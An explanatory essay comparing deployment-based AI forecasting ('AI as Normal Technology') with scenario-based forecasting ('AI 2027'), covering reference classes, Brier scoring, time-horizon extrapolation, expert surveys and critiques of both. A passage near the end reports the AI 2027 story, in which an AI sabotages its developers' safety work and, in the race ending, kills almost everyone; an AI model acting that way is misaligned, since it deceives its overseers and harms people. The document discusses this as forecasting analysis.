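# Forecasting AI from everyday deployment or from far-reaching scenarios

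## What are the two ways of forecasting AI?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and how it will affect work, the economy and public safety. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to decide what to regulate, build or study. Forecasters take two approaches. In deployment-based forecasting, they reason from how organisations put AI into service, how people adopt it and what they use it for, usually with earlier technologies as a guide. In scenario-based forecasting, they work through a detailed, dated story of how events could unfold, usually starting from trends in what AI systems can do. The best-known statement of each approach appeared in April 2025, and people have argued since about which leads to better forecasts and decisions.

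Both kinds of forecaster could answer this question: what will AI have done to office work by 2030?

A deployment-based forecaster would probably start by counting the work hours in which people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request), but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Then she would look at how long offices took to change after earlier machines arrived. She might conclude that by 2030 AI will assist with perhaps a fifth of office hours, and that most job titles will remain while the work itself changes somewhat. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports a similar forecast from the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who expect generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030.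 The public's median guess was 10%.

A scenario-based forecaster might start by supposing that AI can write nearly all software by 2027. In this scenario, AI companies then use it to speed up their own research, and better systems follow within months. One of these systems can do anything a remote employee does on a computer, and firms buy it because their rivals have. By 2030, AI could do most of what office workers do now, and how many of them still have jobs depends on what governments and employers did in the previous two years.

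Someone could accept every number in the first answer and still believe the second, if 2028 turns out to be unlike 2024.

### The two statements of April 2025

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. They therefore argue that its large economic and social effects will take decades, because people and institutions change slowly. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They offer their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

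Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and other colleagues. It mainly argues that AI could far surpass human abilities within a few years, once it takes over AI research. As dkalish recounts in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by March 2027 the scenario includes a superhuman AI programmer that works at 30 times a person's speed. An arms race between the United States and China follows, and the ending depends on whether developers succeed in giving the systems human values. For the years before AI's abilities take off, the forecasters largely extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

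Later in 2025, members of both teams wrote a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which identifies their disagreement more precisely than either original. The disagreement concerns strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply, including learning and adapting to new situations. Both teams accept that AI will broadly behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would be anything but normal. They disagree about whether it is coming. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen expected AI research to speed up sharply through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces AI even better at that research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this loop to run into limits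 outside the laboratory.

When *AI 2027* came out, the three men's median dates for strong AGI were already later than the year in the title, at 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay, they had slipped to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In November 2026 the team moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They drew on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that AI progress at the company Anthropic is now about twice its historical rate. Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community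 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

### The working vocabulary

Capability means what an AI system can do under test conditions. Researchers commonly measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score systems. Deployment means putting a system into service so that people can use it. Diffusion is the spread of actual use through people, firms and institutions, together with the changes in work that make the use worthwhile. For example, a law firm deploys AI when it gives every employee a licence, and diffusion has progressed when the partners staff and bill their cases differently because of it.

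Anyone who reasons from precedent also needs a reference class, which is the group of past cases to compare with, and a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that group. If a forecaster lists ten earlier office technologies and finds that two cut clerical employment by a tenth within eight years of going on sale, her base rate is 20%. She can then adjust it for whatever seems special about AI.

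Choosing the right reference class is difficult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, reports that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. It also notes that the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A forecaster who classes AI with factory electrification will expect a long wait, unlike one who classes it with online software, although signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. Forecasters can't use base rates alone to determine which class is right. Believers in strong AGI would add that no past technology belongs in the same class as AI.

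### How to score a forecast

Forecasters of either kind can state what they believe as a probability, and then there is a standard way to mark them. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Take the statement "In 2030, generative AI will assist at least 18% of American work hours." Forecaster A gives it 80% and forecaster B gives it 30%. If it comes true, A scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and B scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it turns out false, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.09. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Over many questions one takes the average. (Brier's original version added up the squares for both possible outcomes, so its numbers are twice as large.)

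Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For example, if she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25.

Nobody can apply the Brier score to either of the 2025 texts as it stands. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities. The scenario team published median dates, but a median date gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then, so the forecast scores 0.25 on that date whether or not the event has happened. Scoring a scenario requires splitting it into separate dated statements and getting a probability for each.

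Questions with clear answers also tend to be narrow. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the question defines parity by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecaster could score very well on it while knowing very little about office work.

### Three contrasts that the debate runs together

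AI forecasts differ in how far ahead they look, whether they focus on use or capability, and how dramatic their content is. These are separate contrasts, and real forecasts often combine them in ways that don't fit the common picture of deployment-based forecasts as near-term, focused on use and ordinary, and scenario-based forecasts as distant, focused on capability and dramatic.

The far-reaching scenario covers a shorter period than the forecast based on everyday deployment. *AI 2027* put its most startling events within about three years of publication. The longest-range claim in the Asterisk essay comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also expect AI's diffusion to take decades.

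Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can draw on data about how it is used. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecast the full automation of coding partly from such data. Their earlier method extended a benchmark trend in the length of coding task that AI can complete, but they had come to doubt that anyone could say what length amounts to full automation. Their favoured replacement was based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1.5 means that engineers work one and a half times as fast, so AI adds 0.5. The method estimates how long that added part takes to double, then extends the doubling until it reaches the level that full automation would imply. The technology writer Ramez Naam also used data on real work, but to dispute benchmark-based forecasts. *The Most Important Charts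 in AI are Wrong* used records from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks than those forecasts project, and that the gap is widening.

Either way of forecasting can produce ordinary or dramatic predictions. The scenario team agreed in the joint essay that they would not be all that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a standard website. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, much as the industrial revolution did with physical ones. Economists use scenarios as well. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which the fastest scenarios for 2030 included growth at levels unseen since the Second World War and a smaller share of people in the labour force. A scenario can also be near-term and mundane, such as an insurer's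 day-by-day account of what its claims department would do if its AI supplier went down for a week next March.

So the two labels describe only what a forecaster reasons from, not how far ahead she looks, what she predicts or how alarming her prediction is.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts of "AGI" or "the impact of AI" can differ by decades because they refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, companies build it into products and workflows that many people use. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, employment or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first event and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore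 both be right.

Anthropic supplies a live example. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, a survey by the company's own researchers and outside economists, found that more than half of its staff think AI could, by 2030, handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now. Among American workers generally, 5% expect that of their own jobs. One of the survey's authors is Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported. The staff were forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2030, and McCrory was describing measured effects in 2026. The two are compatible. (People who work at an AI company are hardly a neutral sample, and many of them write software, where AI is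 strong.)

This resolves only part of the dispute. The 2030 and 2045 predictions are compatible only if 15 years can pass between AGI and a large effect on jobs, which the scenario side doubts. Sarma and colleagues concede that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did, because software can be distributed over the internet almost instantly and a capable enough AI might help deploy itself.

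They also cite survey figures that seem to show the lag directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labour" by 2116. A year earlier the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for full automation by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as capability.

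That explanation looks wrong. In this survey, high-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Sarma and colleagues at one point attach a milder definition to the figure, about "most human professions", which comes from an older survey.) The instructions to respondents included the line "Think feasibility, not adoption", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. The labour question was likewise about when machines *could* take over every occupation, whether or not employers let them. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why they would need another 69 years to be able to do every occupation.

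*AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* records that some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual respondent contradicted themselves. But such a large gap between the answers to two similar questions suggests that much of the difference came from the wording.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, published the results of a newer round in September 2026. The date for high-level machine intelligence had moved up to 2042 and the date for automating all occupations to 2098, so the gap was still 56 years. According to Portfolio, the survey team say it is unclear why the gap is so large. The 1,580 usable answers date from December 2024, before either of the April 2025 texts existed. About one in ten of the researchers invited had replied, and the team think the sample probably underrepresents people at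 the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The figures are decent evidence that AI researchers' expectations had been moving earlier, but poor evidence of how long diffusion takes, because neither question was about that.

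## Why start from deployment?

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow change on the steps between a new AI method and a changed workplace, not on what AI researchers expect. They argue that each step has its own speed limit, and that making AI more capable lifts few of those limits.

### Four steps and their speed limits

They adapted the steps from the theory of how innovations spread, a long-established branch of social science. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan applies all four steps to the large language models behind chatbots. Researchers invent the models. Companies build them into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users try the products and make simple apps for themselves. Finally, society adapts, and people get extremely personalized software.

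Inventing methods takes time partly because researchers concentrate on popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, which nearly all current AI uses, and they have since spent most of a decade on a single design, the transformer. Johan Chu and James Evans, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, examined over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. This can't have slowed AI much so far, given how quickly its methods have improved. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

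Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to illustrate the step from method to product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more conditions and collect better data for the next version. That loop has taken more than two decades because letting cars learn by crashing would kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wider problem the capability-reliability gap, meaning that an AI system may manage a task in a demonstration but still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Companies also have to learn how each customer works, which the customer's employees often know but haven't written down.

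Once a product exists, people have to get used to it. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. That figure comes from AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor have developed their essay. They concede that AI companies can now release a new ability to everybody at once, which removes one old delay and has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

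Individual habits change predictably, but organisations and laws may hardly change at all. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the drawbacks are now clear, and factory owners gained little from electricity until they had rebuilt their factories around it. There are also good reasons to delay where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" in the tests were ones doctors had already spotted.

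These limits add up to decades only if the steps can't run separately. The technology writer Steve Newman makes that assumption explicit in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. In *AI 2027*, a company develops vastly superhuman AI more or less in isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers need lessons that only real use can teach, so each round of progress has to wait for the previous round to spread. Newman also mentions that AI might develop some skills, such as coding, entirely in the lab, and become so good at them that it picks up others without much feedback. Much of the difference between the two sides' timelines depends on whether that is true.

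### Where benefits and risks arise

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize the essay as a claim about causes. They argue that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, and that many decisions come between the invention of a method and its deployment. Product designers, employers, regulators and users can all intervene during that process. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people should worry less about how fast capability grows and put more effort into deployment.

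Phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into handing over a password, is an example. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the harm depends on what the user does with the email. Training the model to refuse such requests would block honest customers, and a thief could still get the email by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces. Email filters and browser warnings catch the attack where it would do damage, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

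The same claim determines which news matters to a forecaster. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people were disappointed, and interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these new readers had misunderstood it. They had never predicted that capability would stall, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. The relevant evidence would be how many people use AI, for how long and for what.

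They also warn that a firm can use AI heavily and gain little, because AI often speeds up a part of the work that earlier software had already made fast, without removing the bottleneck. In law, competition can also cancel the gain. If both sides can draft motions twice as fast, each may file more of them, and the client's bill stays the same.

### What a test score is worth

If the effects come with deployment, benchmark scores are a poor guide to them. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very little evidence of whether it could practise law. The exam tests knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at retrieving, much more than the skills lawyers need in practice. So it has low construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what people take it to measure.

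They think the problem is systematic, because benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that are easy to mark, and those tend to matter least. It is easy to mark an AI system that sorts legal requests by area of law, because each request has a right answer. Court filings are much harder to mark, since good lawyers disagree about strategy, but a machine that could prepare them would change the profession far more than one that sorted requests.

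Forecasting questions have the same problem. People who run forecasting sites need outcomes that nobody can dispute, so they define milestones by narrow skills, which is why Metaculus's parity question is about exams. If AI passes those exams, a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 but still doesn't know whether law firms will hire fewer trainees.

Coding has since provided a partial test of this argument, with mixed results. In an April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems, but that its effect on real software engineering appeared modest. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said that AI was already writing most of the code. Someone who had taken the coding benchmarks at face value would have been less surprised by that than a reader of the essay. But anyone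 who used the benchmarks to predict the end of software engineering as a job would have been wrong so far, because according to Narayanan the number of employed engineers is still growing.

### Measure first, then predict

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to put less effort into prediction until they can measure the present better. Both sides can see how people use AI today but still disagree about whether it is spreading fast. If they can't settle that, they won't be able to agree on whose forecasts were right when the predicted dates arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor even doubt that people will necessarily recognize AGI once someone has built it.

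Narayanan and Kapoor have built several projects on this idea. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs benchmarks on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In September 2025, they planned to turn HAL into an early warning system that would detect when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. In April 2026, they and many colleagues introduced CRUX, which they describe as a project for testing AI on long, messy tasks.

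The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, reports a call for developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The distinction matters to a buyer. An agent that always handles 80 of an office's 100 routine tasks and always fails at the other 20 is useful, since the office can keep those 20 for its staff. An agent that has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task has the same average score, but someone has to check everything it does.

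They also check other people's claims. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly for $916, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) responded by arguing for independent evaluation. In August Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The essay draws on two case studies, which is thin support for a claim about agents in general. They partly acknowledge this in their subtitle, "Early evidence".

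The people who tell everyone to look at deployment have also built many tests of capability, which is a little odd. They explain that a large effect requires a certain level of capability, but that reaching this level is often not enough. They say that when agents do reach it, everyone will see much more clearly how strong the remaining barriers are.

### Why they write no scenario for 2035

The *AI 2027* team often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and the two reply that it will look pretty much like 2025. The team then ask about 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor don't have an answer, which the team regard as a defect in their theory.

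Narayanan and Kapoor don't see the lack of a dated story as a defect. They think such a story makes sense to someone who believes that the technology largely drives events. They believe that the same technology could lead to very different outcomes depending on people, institutions and politics, and they describe their own view as partly a recommendation. They also doubt that anyone can see that far ahead. At the start of the industrial revolution, people could usefully have planned for an industrial society, but they could not have predicted electricity or computers.

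Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's capabilities are easier to forecast than its social effects, because those effects come from the interaction between the technology and its users, and nobody can predict them from the design. They call the predictions about technology in *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, "eerily accurate". Its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, as Kokotajlo later conceded to one of them. Few observers foresaw how many people would take up AI companions, or that some users would develop delusions in long exchanges with flattering chatbots. Many predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but this had not happened by September 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even if AI stopped improving, its social effects in three to five years would be "anyone's guess".

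Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that transformation will take decades is in tension with their view that nobody can guess what society will do with AI in five years, because how fast organisations take up AI is itself a social matter. One possible reply is that totals are easier to predict than particulars, just as an insurer can estimate next year's car crashes without knowing who will crash. But insurers can do this because they have records of millions of drivers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor have only a handful of general-purpose technologies to draw on.

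### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, answered the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff to use the sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can just type in the case.

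Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two figures are so far apart that they presumably measure different things, and neither shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment. Still, Alexander has found a real gap in the original argument. An institution's slowness matters much less when a person in it can adopt a tool alone.

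His claim about pace seems right for some industries and wrong for others. A reckless software company can force its rivals to copy it by taking their customers, but a reckless hospital is more likely to get sued. The essay's own example, self-driving cars, counts against his claim. Cruise and Uber were laxer about safety than Waymo, and Cruise lost its licence while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

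Alexander also rejects the idea that slow feedback from the real world is a fixed limit. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so if a self-driving system needs decades, he argues, it must be learning far less from each hour on the road, and engineers can improve that. This argument is good for driving but weaker for the essay's other examples, such as drug testing, where a trial can take years because patients need years to respond, however quickly the researcher learns. Alexander replies that a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, could help clear such bottlenecks, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

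Above all, he thinks ordinary adoption is irrelevant because the adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its own model for research, and its staff are better at using AI than anyone else. The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it offers no reply on that subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, because they felt he had mostly talked past them. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter they did respond on recursive self-improvement, which he treats as the central disagreement. They expect it to stop short of superintelligence because of outside limits that a better design wouldn't remove. In a footnote they are less confident, acknowledging that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.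 This makes Alexander's question much more central to their view than the main text suggests.

### Could anything prove them wrong?

Alexander complained that he couldn't get a timeline out of them. He guessed from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they expected something radically new in 50 to 100 years, but said this was only a guess.

The authors' own description of their thesis lends some support to this charge. They call it "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim", and say that anyone who shares their view of the causes accepts it, whatever effects AI turns out to have. They even count *AI 2027*, the rival forecast, among the futures that human choices could bring about, which makes their own forecast hard to score.

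The word "deployed" causes a similar difficulty. Suppose an AI company uses an unreleased model for its own research and something goes badly wrong. If internal use counts as deployment, the harm arose in deployment, and so would every other harm AI could do. If it doesn't count, the claim can be false, and Alexander has identified where it might fail.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, finds another claim that is true by construction. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI. Since the people get to use the AI, any improvement in it counts for them too. She recalls that Garry Kasparov, after losing to a chess computer in 1997, argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the computer alone. By about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor grant the point for chess,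 where speed is decisive, and say such tasks are relatively few. She replies with the prediction of protein structures, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. But "relatively few" can absorb a lot of counterexamples before anyone has to give it up, so this doesn't settle much.

Her other main objection, that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and not about AI, is weaker, at least as an objection to the forecast. She may be right, but predicting what offices will be like in 2030 requires knowing about institutions. She also concedes that the authors are probably closer to right on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

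Newman offers a more usable version of the thesis, which he reduces to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in charge and not skimp on safety. The prediction can clearly turn out false, and checking it requires the forecaster to go back to watching capability. Newman reaches the same conclusion, while Narayanan and Kapoor say people don't need to worry about capability so much.

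They have made firmer commitments elsewhere. In the essay, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In May 2025 they published "AGI is not a milestone", which argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. A single such threshold would refute that claim, and HAL, if it works as planned, should help to show when agents have crossed one. Large effects within months of the crossing would be strong evidence against the thesis. If the effects are still small years later, forecasters on the scenario side will need to explain why.

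They made their boldest claim in a June 2026 essay, "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". Narayanan explained the reasoning to Mounk as a "decide, execute, deliver" sandwich. Roughly a third of an engineer's job is deciding what to build and how, a third is writing and fixing the code, and a third is checking it, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility for it. AI reduces the time spent on the middle third. If it cut that time to nothing and left the rest unchanged, a three-day job would take two days, so an engineer could produce at most one and a half times as much. Narayanan says the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved, which would make the gain smaller still.

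This can be checked, because if engineers' output triples with no drop in quality, AI must be taking over the deciding and delivering too. Mounk asked why that shouldn't happen within three, five or ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around AI from the start. Narayanan called this a key disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a bigger transformation. He is right that the size of the transformation is a separate question from its timing. But this means that speed limits, which are a reason to expect slow change, can't justify the word "won't", because slow change could still end with engineers being replaced. To justify it, he also has to claim that customers and courts will go on insisting on a human who answers for the work. That is plausible today, but it depends on the kind of social choice he considers unpredictable.

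A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports another test. Narayanan apparently said in an interview that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The comment doesn't define "fairly general", so the two sides could still disagree about whether an assistant met the test.

### Quarrels with the word "normal"

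Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, and the post's author can't see how anyone would call that normal. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some of this. They say that by "normal" they never meant mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title but wouldn't have signalled what they were arguing against.

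Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to the word "normal" from the opposite side. She thinks the people who warn of superintelligence wildly exaggerate what AI can do. In her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), she pointed out that the same two men had published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, and asked what had changed. In her view, AI still doesn't work as advertised, so perhaps people have just got used to the deception. She argues that calling AI normal places it in a story in which technology always moves forward and the rest of us adjust. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in post-war America and argued that corporate and military interests shaped it while engineers presented it as neutral progress.

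Some of this criticism is misplaced, because Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that technology determines what society does, and they insist as firmly as she does that people have a choice. But she also asks who makes that choice, which their four steps don't address. When a school district buys an AI tutor, its pupils become users whether they like it or not. They look the same in the adoption figures as people who chose the product themselves, and a forecaster who can't tell the two groups apart may badly misjudge what happens when the contract comes up for renewal.

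## Why start from scenarios, and do scenarios mislead?

Narayanan and Kapoor won't write a story about 2035 because they think too many futures are possible. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* just one of many possible futures and said the real one would probably differ from it in many ways. He and his colleagues wrote it anyway because they think people who work through one future in detail notice things they would miss in a general argument. But both readers and writers of a detailed story can come to believe more than the evidence supports.

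### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, as he recalls in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Larsen joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say they wrote the scenario one period at a time. They decided what would happen up to mid-2025, then what would follow from that, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. More than 100 people gave them feedback, and they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of the people and governments involved and act on their incentives.

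Each game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team starts there because it is the last point that feels anywhere close to "a robust prediction". Most games end with superintelligence. Governments barely react in some games, and a world war breaks out in a few.

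The published story goes well past that point. By autumn 2027, the company's AI is better at research than its staff, who find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. Someone quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they press on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they take a few months to switch to a safer design, which works. The authors wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. Lifland says they added the slowdown ending partly to show what success would look like, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were.

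### Where the dates came from

The team published long calculations alongside the story. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. They define this as AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its computing budget.

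One of their methods extends a trend METR found in AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They started from a model that succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, and estimated that this length was doubling every four and a half months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks of about a month and a half, or 250 working hours. That is 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about ten doublings. At a constant pace, ten doublings take 45 months, from March 2025 to the end of 2028.

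But the two forecasters thought progress might well speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Then the sum is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 29 months

That gives August 2027. The full model also allows for the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap, and for the help AI gives its own developers along the way. Changing the assumed shape of the curve therefore moves the date by 16 months, and the data gave little basis for choosing between the shapes. METR's doubling time had been seven months over the whole period since 2019 and three and a half months since 2024, but the later figure rested on few data points. Jurkovic gave steady growth a 50% chance and acceleration 40%. The forecasters were even less sure how capable AI had to become. Lifland estimated that it would need to manage ten-year tasks on an extended version of METR's test, with an 80% range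 for task length of one month to 1,200 years.

Their other method starts from the date when AI masters a set of research-engineering tasks, then adds the months it needs for each remaining skill. FutureSearch, which supplied independent forecasts, accepted the list of skills but expected progress to take longer, and *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains why. For example, its forecasters allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without ready-made tests of its code, while Jurkovic allowed three. After everyone had adjusted for factors outside the models, the median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

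In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the work relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They also disclosed a programming error that had made one model's date about nine months too early. The team's new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had, but the team's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

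None of these models produced the year in the title. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The forecast of computing power was finished early and used directly in the story. The work on timelines came later, when moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the calculations mainly explain the authors' reasoning.

AI 2027 says in a footnote that 2027 is roughly its authors' mode, the single year they consider most likely. A mode can fall well before a median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, gives no other year more than 10%, and spreads most of the rest over the following decades, 2027 is her mode even though she expects to wait much longer. Someone who reads only the story, which confidently dates events to the month, could easily miss the footnote.

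### What the authors gain from a story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the fullest defence of using scenarios. Anyone who writes a scenario has to keep answering "what happens next?", which makes assumptions harder to hide. Suppose someone proposes retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments did after earlier waves of automation. To write a scenario in which this happens, she has to say which jobs the workers move into, and why an AI that can do their old jobs can't do the new ones.

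Writing a scenario can also expose contradictions. While drafting a later scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed the policies they recommend today.

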